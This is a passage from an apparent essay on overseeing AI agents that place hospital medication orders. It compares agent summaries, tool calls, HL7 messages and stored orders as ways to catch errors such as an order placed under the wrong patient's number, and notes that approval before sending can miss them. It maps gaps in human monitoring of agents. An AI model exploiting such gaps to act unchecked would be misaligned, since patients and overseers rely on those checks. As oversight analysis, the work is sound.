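| The agent uses another patient's number | Probably names the right patient | The wrong number | No order in the right patient's chart |

The summary is the easiest to read but the least useful here, because the agent writes it from the same understanding that produced the error. The tool call is more useful, but it doesn't show what the tool server does with it. The final HL7 message would show the milligrams, but few physicians can read HL7. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that people struggled to supervise agents that used unfamiliar tools, such as an agent that wrote web code to make slides.

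Only the stored order reveals all four errors, and it does so in a form hospital staff already know. But it doesn't exist until the agent has sent the order, so a physician who approves the order beforehand can see at most a prediction of what will be stored. Someone would have to check the stored order afterwards, or the pharmacy system would have to hold it until they did.

*Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), written for an association of health record suppliers, argues that agents act faster than anyone can watch, so supervision has to rely on the record of what they did. That record needs to include what the older system stored, as well as the agent's calls and the replies to them.

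Even the stored record can look right when it is wrong. At VA, records had the correct drug names but the wrong underlying identifiers.
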